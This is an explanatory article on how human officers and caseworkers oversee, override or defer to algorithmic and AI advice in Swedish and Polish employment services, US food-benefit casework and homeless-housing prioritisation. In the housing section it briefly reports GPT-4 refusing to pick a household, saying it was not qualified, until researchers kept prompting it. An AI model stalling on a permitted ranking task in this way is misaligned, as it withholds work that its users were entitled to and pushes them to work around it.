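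The officer sees only the recommendation, which is independent job search, job search assistance (coaching and job referrals from a private company), or intensive support such as training or a language course. Because the score is hidden, the officer cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one.

The model was not very accurate. The agency reported that the model classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. The model relied heavily on neighbourhood data because the agency had little information about individuals. Its training records were also incomplete. When the agency checked case files by hand, 20 to 25 percent contained notes of a job or full-time course that the register had missed.

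Officers therefore had plenty of opportunity to improve on the model. They asked jobseekers about their health, Swedish language skills and obstacles to taking a job, and whether they expected to find work within three months. They could also correct the model's inputs and run it again, which changed the recommendation in about 5 percent of first meetings.

### What the officers changed

Officers overrode 13.5 percent of recommendations, counting only changes between independent search and either kind of programme. These overrides were uneven, according to Rambjer's breakdown of a slightly different version of the sample.

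| Model's recommendation | Officer chose independent search | Officer chose job search assistance | Officer chose intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Officers chose a programme for 9 percent of people when the model recommended independent search, and left 54 percent to search alone when it recommended a programme. Overall, they put 13 percent of people in programmes, compared with the 9 percent the model recommended. About two-thirds of the people in programmes were there against the model's recommendation.

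The zeros reflect a rule that required a committee's approval to move anyone into job search assistance. The agency also strongly discouraged officers from overriding a recommendation for that assistance and required them to record a reason when they did. Officers were otherwise free to decide.

The recommendation seems to have had little influence on borderline cases. The share of people whom officers left to search alone rose smoothly with the score and did not jump at the cut-off, where the recommendation changes. It would have jumped if officers had been deferring to the recommendation, so there is no sign of automation bias here.

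Some of these overrides may not be real disagreements, because the agency's data do not record the officer's decision. Rambjer usually had to infer it from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a course began late, the case could therefore look like an override. Rambjer also counted a referral to a local office as a programme, although the officer may only have wanted a closer assessment.

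### Estimating outcomes that nobody observed

To judge the officers, Rambjer needed to know how people would have fared without a programme, but the data show this only for people who did not get one. Economists call this the selective labels problem. If an officer sends a woman to a training course and she finds a job, nobody knows whether she would have found one anyway.

Rambjer measures need-based targeting by the share of people left to search alone who find full-time work within six months. If two decision-makers leave the same proportion to search alone, the one whose group finds work at a higher rate has kept more of the programme places for people who would have struggled on their own.

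A fair comparison has to hold fixed the proportion of people left to search alone. Under the officers' decisions, 56.5 percent of those searching alone found work, almost the same as the estimated 56.6 percent under the model. But the officers left fewer people to search alone, so if they had chosen well, their rate should have been higher.

The officers' rate comes directly from the records, but the model's rate is harder to determine because officers gave programmes to some people the model would not have selected. Rambjer used a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) for American bail hearings, where nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

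The solution depends on jobseekers being matched with officers more or less at random. A jobseeker picks a time, and the booking system assigns an officer without regard to the case. Rambjer checked that characteristics such as age, education and country of birth did not predict whether a jobseeker met a strict or a generous officer. Differences between officers' results should therefore come from their decisions rather than from which jobseekers they met.

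Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would leave everyone above a certain score to search for work alone. When officers leave 80 percent of this group to search alone, 62 percent of the group get work. When officers leave 90 percent, 60 percent get work. No officer leaves the whole group to search alone, but a straight line through these two points gives an estimate that 58 percent would get work under the model. Rambjer repeated the calculation at many cut-offs, then compared each officer with the model at the cut-off that left the same proportion to search alone.

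The method requires no assumption about whether programmes work, but it depends on extending the line correctly. The extension is fairly short, because officers left between 71 and 97 percent of people to search alone. Rambjer also tried doing without it, by assuming the best and worst possible outcomes for everyone whose unaided result was unknown. The resulting range was wide enough to include both the officers' performance and the model's, so very little can be concluded from the data without the extension.

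### Less help for those at risk, and fewer jobs

The officers scored 1.3 percentage points below the model on need-based targeting, and only 20 percent of them beat it. The model itself was just 1.8 points better than choosing at random, so the overrides removed most of a small advantage. The officers remained about 0.5 points better than random. (One passage in the paper puts them below random, but its table of results and the other two figures put them above.)

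The agency's own rules also weakened the targeting. Their cut-offs changed with time out of work, which moved places towards people who had already been unemployed for a long time. Ranking people by the original score alone would have beaten random choice by 2.8 points. The shift may have been deliberate, because the government had told the agency to prioritise this group as well as people at risk of long-term unemployment.

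Rambjer used a separate comparison for total employment, including people in programmes. Officers met similar jobseekers, so if overrides helped, officers who overrode often should have had better results than those who rarely did, but their results were worse. Going from no overrides to the average rate reduced the share of people in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point.

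The estimated loss after 12 months was about 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Rambjer could follow fewer than half of the jobseekers for that long. Total earnings were about 3 percent lower over both periods.

People on a course have less time to look for work, so putting more people in programmes would reduce employment at first even if the programmes worked. This explains only part of the loss. The estimate shrank only slightly when Rambjer excluded people who were still in a programme at the follow-up, and most of the effect came from which people the officers chose rather than how many. But a year may be too short for the benefits of training to appear.

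### The person most at risk and the person who gains most

An officer could target less by need and still be right, because the measure doesn't include how much a programme helps. Suppose a course has one place left and there are two jobseekers, Karin and Johan.

| | Chance of work without the course | Chance with the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Johan | 45% | 65% | 20 points |

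The model recommends Karin, who is less likely to find work alone. If she gets the place, the expected number of jobs between them is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, compared with 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 if Johan gets it. Even with perfect predictions, the model would still recommend Karin, because it predicts what happens without help.

Choosing Karin is not necessarily a mistake. The Swedish government wants to help people at high risk and to raise employment, and these aims conflict here. Rambjer represents the value of giving someone a place as

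*α*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *α*)*g*

where *p* is the chance of finding work without the programme, *g* is the gain from it, and *α* is the weight on need, from 0 to 1. Karin's value is 0.80*α* + 0.05(1 − *α*), and Johan's is 0.55*α* + 0.20(1 − *α*). The two are equal when *α* is 0.375. A government that puts more weight than that on need should choose Karin, and one that puts less should choose Johan.

If the gain from a programme always falls as the chance of finding work without help rises, the person most at risk also gains most and the conflict disappears. Rambjer argues that ranking by risk is best only under this condition. The condition is stricter than necessary, since in the example a government with *α* at 0.5 would still choose Karin even though Johan gains more, but the general point holds. Earlier studies cited by Rambjer mostly find larger gains among people at higher risk, but they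 compare broad groups, which can still contain many pairs like Karin and Johan.

Bail is simpler in this respect than assigning job courses, because detention always prevents misconduct before trial by the person detained, while a course may not help the person who takes it. Detaining the defendants who pose the greatest risk therefore prevents the most misconduct.

The proposed Los Angeles housing model deals with the problem by estimating the gain from each kind of help. Rambjer points out that this takes randomised experiments or very detailed records, both of which employment services find hard to get. An officer who has spoken to Johan might notice that he lacks only one certificate, which a model trained to predict unemployment would not take into account.

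### Poor predictions or other aims

If Swedish officers had been choosing people like Johan, need-based targeting would have fallen but employment should have risen. Instead, employment fell too. Rambjer thinks the most likely explanation is that officers tried to favour people who would benefit but misjudged who they were.

Some of the evidence comes from the reasons officers recorded when they chose independent search even though the model recommended job search assistance. The average chance of finding full-time work within six months without a programme was 55.6 percent across the sample.

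| Recorded reason | People | Found full-time work within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Already working, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 79% |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 62% |
| Already getting help from a body run by employers and unions | 295 | 39% |
| On the board of a company | 448 | 38% |
| Jobseeker declined | 195 | 24% |

The model had recommended help for 502 people whom officers judged likely to find work, and these people did better than average. Officers could evidently recognise some people whose prospects the model had underrated. Rambjer infers that poor prediction cannot explain the whole fall in targeting and that officers must also have had other aims.

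That inference is weaker than it looks. These 502 cases are fewer than 3 percent of all overrides, and they come from follow-up meetings, which tend to be longer and give officers more information. Officers also had to justify the overrides in writing, which may have made them more careful. And officers can predict better than chance but still worse than the model. A further breakdown covers only 69 such cases, but in it just 35 percent of people found work when the officer making this judgement had done worse than the model overall.

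The table shows that many overrides applied the agency's guidelines rather than a prediction. The guidelines exclude people who have a job starting soon, sit on a company board or already get help elsewhere, and the model often lacked this information. When an officer excluded a company director who then remained unemployed, Rambjer's measure counted the decision as poor targeting, even though it followed agency policy.

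Officers also let jobseekers decline help. They could have insisted, and anyone who still refused might have lost benefits. Fewer than a quarter of those who declined found work within six months. Respecting a refusal is defensible, but it left these people without help they probably needed.

Officers did not have to give a reason for the largest group of overrides, the 10,953 people they moved from independent search to intensive support. Nobody knows whether the officers expected these people to struggle, expected the programme to help them, or had another reason. Rambjer concludes that officers tended to put people in programmes that harmed their chances of work, but the separate estimates for each direction of override are too imprecise to establish this.

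Officers may also have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Jobseekers have no personal officer and can meet a different one each time, and a local office takes over once they enter a programme, so an officer who wrongly sends someone on a course may never hear how it turned out.

### Places for natives

The overrides also closed most of the gap between immigrants and natives, mainly by giving programmes to more natives. The model recommended programmes for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of natives. The officers gave them to 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of natives.

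Rambjer regards the original gap as bias in favour of immigrants, because it was much larger than the difference in the two groups' average chances of finding work would justify. Adjusting for that difference left a gap of about 7 points. But the adjustment is based on the assumption that each group's share of places should be proportional to its average need. If a model gives places only to the bottom tenth, a gap could remain even with perfect predictions, because a modest difference in averages can put a far larger share of one group at the bottom. Some of the 7 points may therefore reflect a real difference in need.

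The officers made access to programmes more equal, but the extra places seem to have reduced employment among natives, at least in the short run. At the average override rate, natives' employment was about 1.6 percentage points lower after six months than it would have been without overrides. Rambjer found no clear effect on immigrants, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a similar fall.

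### The minority who do better

The bail study's findings on overrides were even more negative. Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These judges may have had other aims too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual habits, and misconduct before trial barely changed. Defendants' risk was presumably no easier to assess before an election, so some of the overrides at other times must have depended on how much risk a judge was willing to take.

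Overrides could be limited to officers who make them well, but those officers are hard to identify. Swedish officers who outperformed the model had about the same pay and experience as the others, though they overrode it slightly less often (12.2 percent of cases compared with 13.9 percent). Their jobseekers were more likely to be employed after six months (42.7 percent compared with 37.5 percent). This difference is partly circular, because Rambjer identified the officers by the employment of people they had left to search alone, who make up most of their cases. These officers showed no clear advantage in choosing people for programmes.

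A year of results would not reliably identify the officers whose overrides do no harm. The average officer in the study made about 147 decisions, so an officer's employment rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. That is much larger than the officers' average shortfall against the model, which was 1.3 points. An agency could learn that overrides do harm on average long before it knew which officers were exceptions.

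Sweden replaced the model in April 2023. The agency reports that the new one classifies 74.9 percent of outcomes correctly. Officers can now override any recommendation without approval, and the model shows them which facts mattered most to each prediction. This may help them notice what the model has missed, but a more accurate model also leaves them fewer errors to correct, according to the formula for joint accuracy.

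### Poland's obedient clerks

Polish job centres had the opposite pattern. From 2014 to 2019, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 4 percent of cases (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*).

The system was much simpler than Sweden's. It gave 0 to 8 points for answers to 24 questions, multiplied the totals by fixed weights and compared the result with fixed boundaries. But the labour ministry kept the formula secret, so clerks could not recompute a profile as they could an ordinary points score.

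The clerks' agreement is no evidence that the profiles were good. The ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60 percent of people in the middle profile and 20 percent in each of the others, rather than fitting it to data on who found work. It later changed the targets to 70 and 15 percent. In an official evaluation cited by GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44 percent of job-centre staff called the system useless in their daily work, but many still treated the computer as the final decision-maker.

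Clerks had practical reasons to accept the assigned profile. They had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it, and an article published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the rules made profiles difficult to change. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed by HIIG's figures, could apply for very little help. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, attributes the quality of clerks' oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, as well as to the limits of human attention.

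The low rate also excludes changes clerks made before the computer produced a profile. Clerks entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions during an interview, and some chose answers to get the profile they wanted. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk who did this by changing an answer overruled the system, but the records would show that the clerk accepted its recommendation.

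## Food-benefit caseworkers advised by a chatbot

In live agencies, researchers usually have to infer which of a model's recommendations were wrong. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs in social services* by writing a test with known answers and choosing how often the chatbot would be wrong. They tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which helps low-income US households buy food. Good advice made the caseworkers much more accurate, but they could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and on average they would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

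SNAP suits this kind of experiment better than housing does. Any household that meets the rules can get benefits, so nobody has to rank applicants, and questions about the rules have right answers. But the rules are complicated, and these caseworkers may have to help clients with a dozen or more programmes.

### How the test worked

Gosciak and colleagues started from federal records of state agencies' mistakes in SNAP cases. A language model drafted multiple-choice questions about these mistakes, and at least two experienced SNAP auditors verified each answer. Every caseworker answered 45 questions, each with four or five options and a short profile of an imaginary client.

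A control group of 31 saw only the question and the profile. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer. The suggestions came from real language models. For each question, reviewers picked the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one, if the models had produced any. The researchers switched between the two to create ten versions of the chatbot, which were right on 53 to 100 percent of the questions. Only 35 of the 89 questions used across all versions of the test ever came with wrong advice.

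The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average. They said roughly half of the questions resembled situations in their daily work.

### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers without advice answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70 percent for those who had a chatbot. Guessing would have gotten 20 to 25 percent right.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Average for the chatbot | Average for the caseworkers | Shortfall |
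|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | – | 49.0% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57.1% | 6 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73.2% | 13 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76.3% | 22 points |

Between the middle group and the top group, the chatbot's accuracy rose by 11 points and the caseworkers' by only 3. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that people's accuracy stays below that of the good advice they are given. The gap was widest on hard questions. Caseworkers got 22 percent of these right alone and 65 percent when every suggestion was correct, so they still got about a third wrong after being shown the right answer.

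The word "plateau" may overstate the levelling off. A straight line fits the scores at least as well as the three groups do, with each extra point of chatbot accuracy adding 0.57 points to the caseworkers' accuracy. On that reading, caseworkers reject a similar share of correct suggestions however good the chatbot is, and the shortfall grows because a better chatbot makes more correct suggestions. Either way, clients get only part of the benefit when the chatbot improves.

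### When the advice was wrong

On the 35 questions where the chatbot sometimes gave wrong advice, unaided caseworkers were right 38.0 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 72.9 percent with correct advice and fell to 18.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing, with wrong advice.

Wrong advice lowered caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, from 75 to 30 percent. (Gosciak and colleagues call this a fall of about two-thirds, but by their figures it is 60 percent.) Accuracy fell even further, from 79 to 24 percent, among caseworkers who passed a check that they were reading carefully, so carelessness does not seem to explain the drop. These figures are rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

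Caseworkers also did badly on four questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances, such as whether the client was disabled, even though the relevant facts were on the screen. They got 33 percent of these questions right when working alone and 7 percent right when the chatbot was wrong. Fitting the rules to the person is one of the main things a human overseer is supposed to contribute.

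### What the averages imply

These averages provide the values needed for the formula for joint accuracy. With *r* = 0.729 and *c* = 0.185, the accuracy of a caseworker advised by a chatbot of accuracy *a* is

0.729*a* + 0.185(1 − *a*) = 0.185 + 0.544*a*

This is higher than the unaided score of 0.380 when *a* is above 0.36, and lower than the chatbot's own accuracy when *a* is above 0.41. The caseworker and the chatbot together would therefore do better than either alone only if the chatbot were right between 36 and 41 percent of the time, and no agency would knowingly deploy a chatbot that inaccurate.

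The same calculation gives very different thresholds for easy and hard questions.

| Questions | Unaided | With correct advice | With wrong advice | Advice helps if the chatbot's accuracy is above | Obeying the chatbot is better if its accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% | 41% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% | 67% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% | 52% |
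| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% | 29% |

The thresholds are calculated from averages, and Gosciak and colleagues do not report them. The calculation assumes that *r* and *c* stay the same whatever the chatbot's accuracy, and the mix of questions with wrong advice differed somewhat from the mix with correct advice. The straight line fitted to all 45 questions gives higher thresholds, about 48 and 50 percent, because the full test was easier. Both are still below the worst chatbot's accuracy in the experiment, 53 percent.

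If a chatbot were right on 85 of 100 questions like these 35, caseworkers would correct about 3 of its 15 errors and get 23 of the other 85 questions wrong despite correct advice. With its advice, they would answer 65 questions correctly, compared with 38 on their own and 85 for the chatbot alone.

Even a poor chatbot helps caseworkers with hard questions, because they know so little without it. On easy questions, a chatbot has to be right more than four times in five to avoid doing harm. These results suggest that caseworkers who asked for advice only when stuck would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm, provided they can tell when they are stuck.

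### Following by habit

Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). On average, they estimated that the chatbot was right 76 percent of the time, when it was right 86 percent of the time. More than half of the advised caseworkers saw a chatbot that made at most two errors, so many of them had little difference to detect, but those with much worse chatbots did not notice the difference either.

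Caseworkers did not become noticeably more sceptical as the errors accumulated. Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots, or between the start and the end of the test. A caseworker's own record did predict agreement. Someone whose past rate of agreement was 10 points higher was about 7 points more likely to accept the next suggestion.

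By a rough calculation, caseworkers were only slightly more likely to switch to correct advice than to wrong advice. The calculation assumes that correct advice never made anyone abandon a correct answer and that wrong advice never led anyone to one. On the 35 questions, caseworkers who would have been wrong alone switched to correct advice about 56 percent of the time, while those who would have been right alone switched to wrong advice about 51 percent of the time. An overseer with good judgement would switch often in the first case and rarely in the second.

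Underreliance is hard to fix by urging caseworkers to trust the chatbot, because they would then accept more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. Gosciak and colleagues think that unused correct advice is the much larger problem as chatbots improve, and they are right if every mistake counts equally.

The test counted each mistake as one wrong answer, but some mistakes may be worse than others. If a caseworker wrongly tells a client to apply, the state agency can refuse the application. But a client who is wrongly told they don't qualify may never apply, which leaves the agency with no application to review.

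### What the test left out

The caseworkers had almost no independent information. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, although 63 percent said that in their normal work they used Google at least once a day to answer clients' questions, and many also asked colleagues. They had no client to question, and the chatbot's suggestions were fixed, so they could not ask it for clarification. The suggestions lacked the quotations from official rules that a real chatbot might provide, and Gosciak and colleagues are studying whether such citations improve accuracy. Caseworkers might therefore catch more errors in their normal work, if they had time to check.

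Other features of the test made the chatbot more useful than it would normally be. Caseworkers did not have to think of a question or word it well, and reviewers had chosen the most helpful correct suggestions. The experiment was modeled on a real chatbot built by Nava, a public benefit corporation that develops technology for government services. That chatbot scored 85 percent on the multiple-choice questions but 76 percent on open-ended versions of them, often because its answers focused on irrelevant details. However, reviewers had also chosen the most plausible errors, which were probably harder to catch than average.

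These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide who gets them. Eligibility workers at government agencies have more training in SNAP and deal with fewer programmes, so they might be better at rejecting wrong advice. But they can also refuse benefits, so following wrong advice could do more harm.

### Nava's pilot

Nava tested the real chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County for 14 weeks. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65 percent of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. Organisations that handled clients quickly used it more than those that worked with the same clients for months.

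This version drew on approved sources, linked to them, and could answer "I don't know." The designers say these guardrails prevent invented answers, but a chatbot can cite a real rule and still misapply it.

The evaluation says that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40 percent. That figure appears to come from the randomised experiment, in which nobody used the live chatbot, rather than from the pilot. Evidence that the tool made the work less burdensome was inconclusive, partly because too few people answered the final survey. (Chen works for Nava and is also one of the researchers behind the experiment.)

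A prompt a week could mean that caseworkers underused the chatbot, or that they asked only when they needed help. In the experiment, advice appeared beside every question, including those that caseworkers could have answered alone, whereas in the pilot they had to choose to ask, which might have protected them from wrong advice on easy questions. Testing this would require a record of what they asked, what they would have answered without help, and whether the chatbot was right.

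User satisfaction is a poor substitute for a controlled test. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. It suggested topics to investigate and drafted editable questions for the worker or the employer. The officials rated the tool highly, and the questions produced with it were better than those in the agency's past records. But in a randomised trial on real historical cases, it improved neither quality nor speed compared with officials who worked without it in the same test environment. An agency that relied only on the ratings and past records would probably have judged the tool a success.

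### How well newer models answer

The suggestions in the Los Angeles experiment came from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and later models are much stronger. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests how well models answer SNAP questions from across the country, with another model playing the client. SNAP experts validated a list of about seven requirements for each answer, and a model's score is the share it meets. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9 percent. The best of the 12 models in the original study, published in June, scored 68.1 percent.

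These scores cannot be compared with the multiple-choice results. An answer that meets five requirements out of seven may be right about whether the client qualifies but leave out a deadline for reporting new income. A caseworker may find this omission harder to catch than a false statement, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. In Skitka's study, training on automation bias did not reduce errors of omission.

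The language model that grades the answers is also imperfect. It agreed with human experts on 81 percent of a sample of requirements and was more often too strict than too lenient, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

Conversation improved the models' scores more than web search did. In the June study, their average score was 28.2 percent when they had to answer immediately without searching the web. It rose to 32.7 percent with web search, 52.7 percent with conversation and 58.4 percent with both. Part of the gain from conversation may be artificial. In the example Vals AI published, the simulated client's instructions included points that a good answer should cover, so the client's follow-up questions could have steered the model towards them.

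Models performed worst on local offices' procedures, recent changes in the law, and cases where several rules interact. An experienced caseworker may have independent information that the chatbot lacks, such as how the local office handles a missed interview. Caseworkers may be less able to correct the chatbot on recent changes in the law, because they may not have caught up with them either.

Vals AI concludes that general-purpose models are not accurate enough to answer SNAP questions unsupervised. The Los Angeles experiment suggests that caseworkers supervising the models would catch few of the errors if they had nothing to check the answers against.

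### AI checks for payment errors

State agencies, which decide who gets SNAP, have started using AI to find mistakes before they pay benefits. A 2025 federal law gave them a strong incentive. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay 5 to 15 percent of the cost of benefits, which the federal government has historically paid in full. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports a national rate of 10.62 percent for the 2025 fiscal year. The rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, and most errors are unintentional.

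Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before a worker approves a case. In three months, the state used it to review 17,500 cases and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per case. Nevada's system gives potential errors a risk score so that staff can check the most likely ones first, and West Virginia expects the same system to be fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce errors, which members of Congress from the state have questioned.

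Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all describe their systems as helping staff, who still make the decisions. But Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, so outsiders cannot tell how often staff have to correct it. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked for records about the tool. The state has reason to be careful, because its earlier automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in two years.

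Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used federal audits of past cases to simulate how such checks might work. In the simulation, a risk score identifies cases likely to contain an error, and a language model reads the file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a pay stub. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6 percent threshold, reviewers got 25 below it with risk scores alone, 19 with AI flags alone and 26 with both. Where risk scores succeeded both alone and combined with flags, using them alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

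The savings depend on assumptions about AI that nobody has yet tested in a SNAP office. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the model would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in the file and that 80 percent of its flags would be right. Reviewers would correct 80 percent of the real errors they were shown, in five minutes each. Staff who checked every flag would therefore fix 64 percent of visible errors. The model would miss income that a client had never reported, because the file would contain no trace of it.

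The simulation also assumes that a false flag only wastes reviewers' time, because they always recognise it and leave the correct payment alone. But caseworkers in Los Angeles often gave up correct answers when the chatbot gave different ones. Reviewers should do better with a flag about wages, since they can check the numbers against the pay stub. They may do much worse with a flag about how several rules apply to an unusual household.

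Under the combined approach, reviewers check only the flagged items in a flagged case, so they can miss errors the machine did not flag. The simulation accounts for this drawback, and the approach still performs better. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions about detection and review time, the combined approach remained cheaper than risk scores alone in most places where both worked.

The penalties could also affect which flags staff override. The payment error rate excludes wrongful denials of eligible people because the government measures those mistakes separately. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 percent of SNAP denials are incorrect. If a reviewer accepts a false flag and refuses an eligible family, the family loses its food benefits, but the state's payment error rate does not rise.

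## Language models that rank homeless households

Researchers could grade the food-benefit caseworkers' answers because SNAP's rules settle who qualifies. No comparable rules settle which of two homeless households should be housed first. An overseer without a correct ranking can still check whether a language model ranks the same households consistently. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two small models rank the same St. Louis households twice and got very different lists. In a follow-up a year later, they got much more consistent rankings, including some from one of the same models.

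### Two ideas of who comes first

Whether a ranking is right depends on its goal. Helping the most vulnerable household may not mean helping the one with the best prospects, just as Karin in the Swedish example was more at risk than Johan but less likely to find work after the course. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) studied how people choose between these goals by surveying 458 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the main task, participants chose ten times which of two households should get transitional housing, knowing that the other would get emergency shelter. They all saw basic facts such as income, household size and disability. Half of them also saw a model's prediction of each household's risk of needing services again within two years, shown as low, medium or high. In a final task, everyone saw only the predictions.

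For the final task, the researchers gave 179 participants no goal. Of these, 94 mostly favoured the household with better prospects, 67 mostly favoured the more vulnerable one, and 18 did neither consistently. Seeing predictions earlier in the survey seems to have shifted people's goals. Among participants with a clear pattern, 65 percent of those who had already seen predictions favoured better prospects, compared with 34 percent of those who had not. (The second group had only 35 people.)

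In the main task, predictions moved participants' choices further apart. With only the basic facts, participants who favoured prospects and those who favoured vulnerability both chose the household with better prospects about 40% of the time. With predictions, the first group chose it 68% of the time and the second group 27%.

Showing caseworkers a risk score may therefore change what they are trying to achieve, and two caseworkers who trust the same score may override a ranking in opposite directions. How the predictions are displayed also affects how often the two goals conflict. Kube and colleagues compared random pairs of real households and found that the goals led to different choices in 1.5 percent of pairs when predictions came in three bands, but in 33.5 percent when they were exact probabilities. Their participants were members of the public, and trained caseworkers might keep more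 firmly to an agency's goal.

Pokharel and colleagues gave the same ten pairs to eight language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked about each pair ten times. Given only the basic facts, a model tended to repeat its answer for a given pair, but it favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others, much as people did. When the models were given only predictions, seven consistently favoured the household with better prospects, while GPT-3.5 consistently favoured the more vulnerable one. An agency that switched models could therefore change its housing policy without meaning to.

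GPT-4 at first refused to choose a household, responding that it was not qualified. The researchers kept prompting it until it picked one, and an agency short of time might do the same.

### Rankings that changed from run to run

The larger experiment used real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, collected in St. Louis from 2021 to 2024. To keep the records confidential, the researchers ran the models on their own computers, so they could use only small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and deepseek-llm-7b-chat. Both are old and far weaker than the best models now available.

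A model cannot reliably sort hundreds of households at once, so the researchers showed it the questionnaire answers of two households at a time and asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing. They compared about 40 percent of all possible pairs, which meant roughly 97,000 comparisons for the families alone. They then used a method called Rank Centrality to turn the choices into a ranking. It works like a token that hops between households, tending to move from the loser of a comparison to the winner. The households where the token spends the most time rank highest.

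The researchers ran the whole process twice with each model. They compared the rankings with each other and with two official scores, the VI-SPDAT and a measure of medical frailty. In the table, 1 means an identical order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Two figures in a cell are for the first and second runs.

| Comparison | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
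| Llama, first run with second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run with second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama with VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Llama with frailty score | −0.01, 0.12 | 0.09, −0.01 | −0.02, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek with frailty score | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.03 |

DeepSeek's two rankings of young people were almost unrelated, so a young person's place in the queue would have depended mainly on which run the agency used. The answers that best explained the rankings also changed between runs. The strongest influence on Llama's ranking of families was moving between other people's sofas in one run and living in a car in the other.

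The researchers conclude that the two models also disagreed with each other. Their tables don't report a correlation between the models' rankings, but Llama's had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT and DeepSeek's had a slight positive one.

Disagreement with the VI-SPDAT is weak evidence against a model, because the questionnaire is a poor measure of vulnerability. The prompt also contained no instruction to favour the most vulnerable. Llama may have favoured households with better prospects, as most of the larger models did when given predictions.

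Comparing the rankings with caseworkers' decisions was also inconclusive. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69 at predicting which single adults received intensive housing help. Llama scored 0.62 in both runs, and DeepSeek about 0.52. Only 68 single adults received such help, so the gap between Llama and the VI-SPDAT could be due to chance. For families and young people, no ranking, including those from the official scores, scored above 0.57. Caseworkers evidently responded to factors that none of the rankings captured, such as eligibility, vacancies or what they knew about a client.

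### Counting contradictions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes how to test a model without an answer key, using chess programs and forecasts as examples. A person may not know the value of a chess position but can tell that two equivalent positions must have the same value. A program that gives them different values is wrong about at least one.

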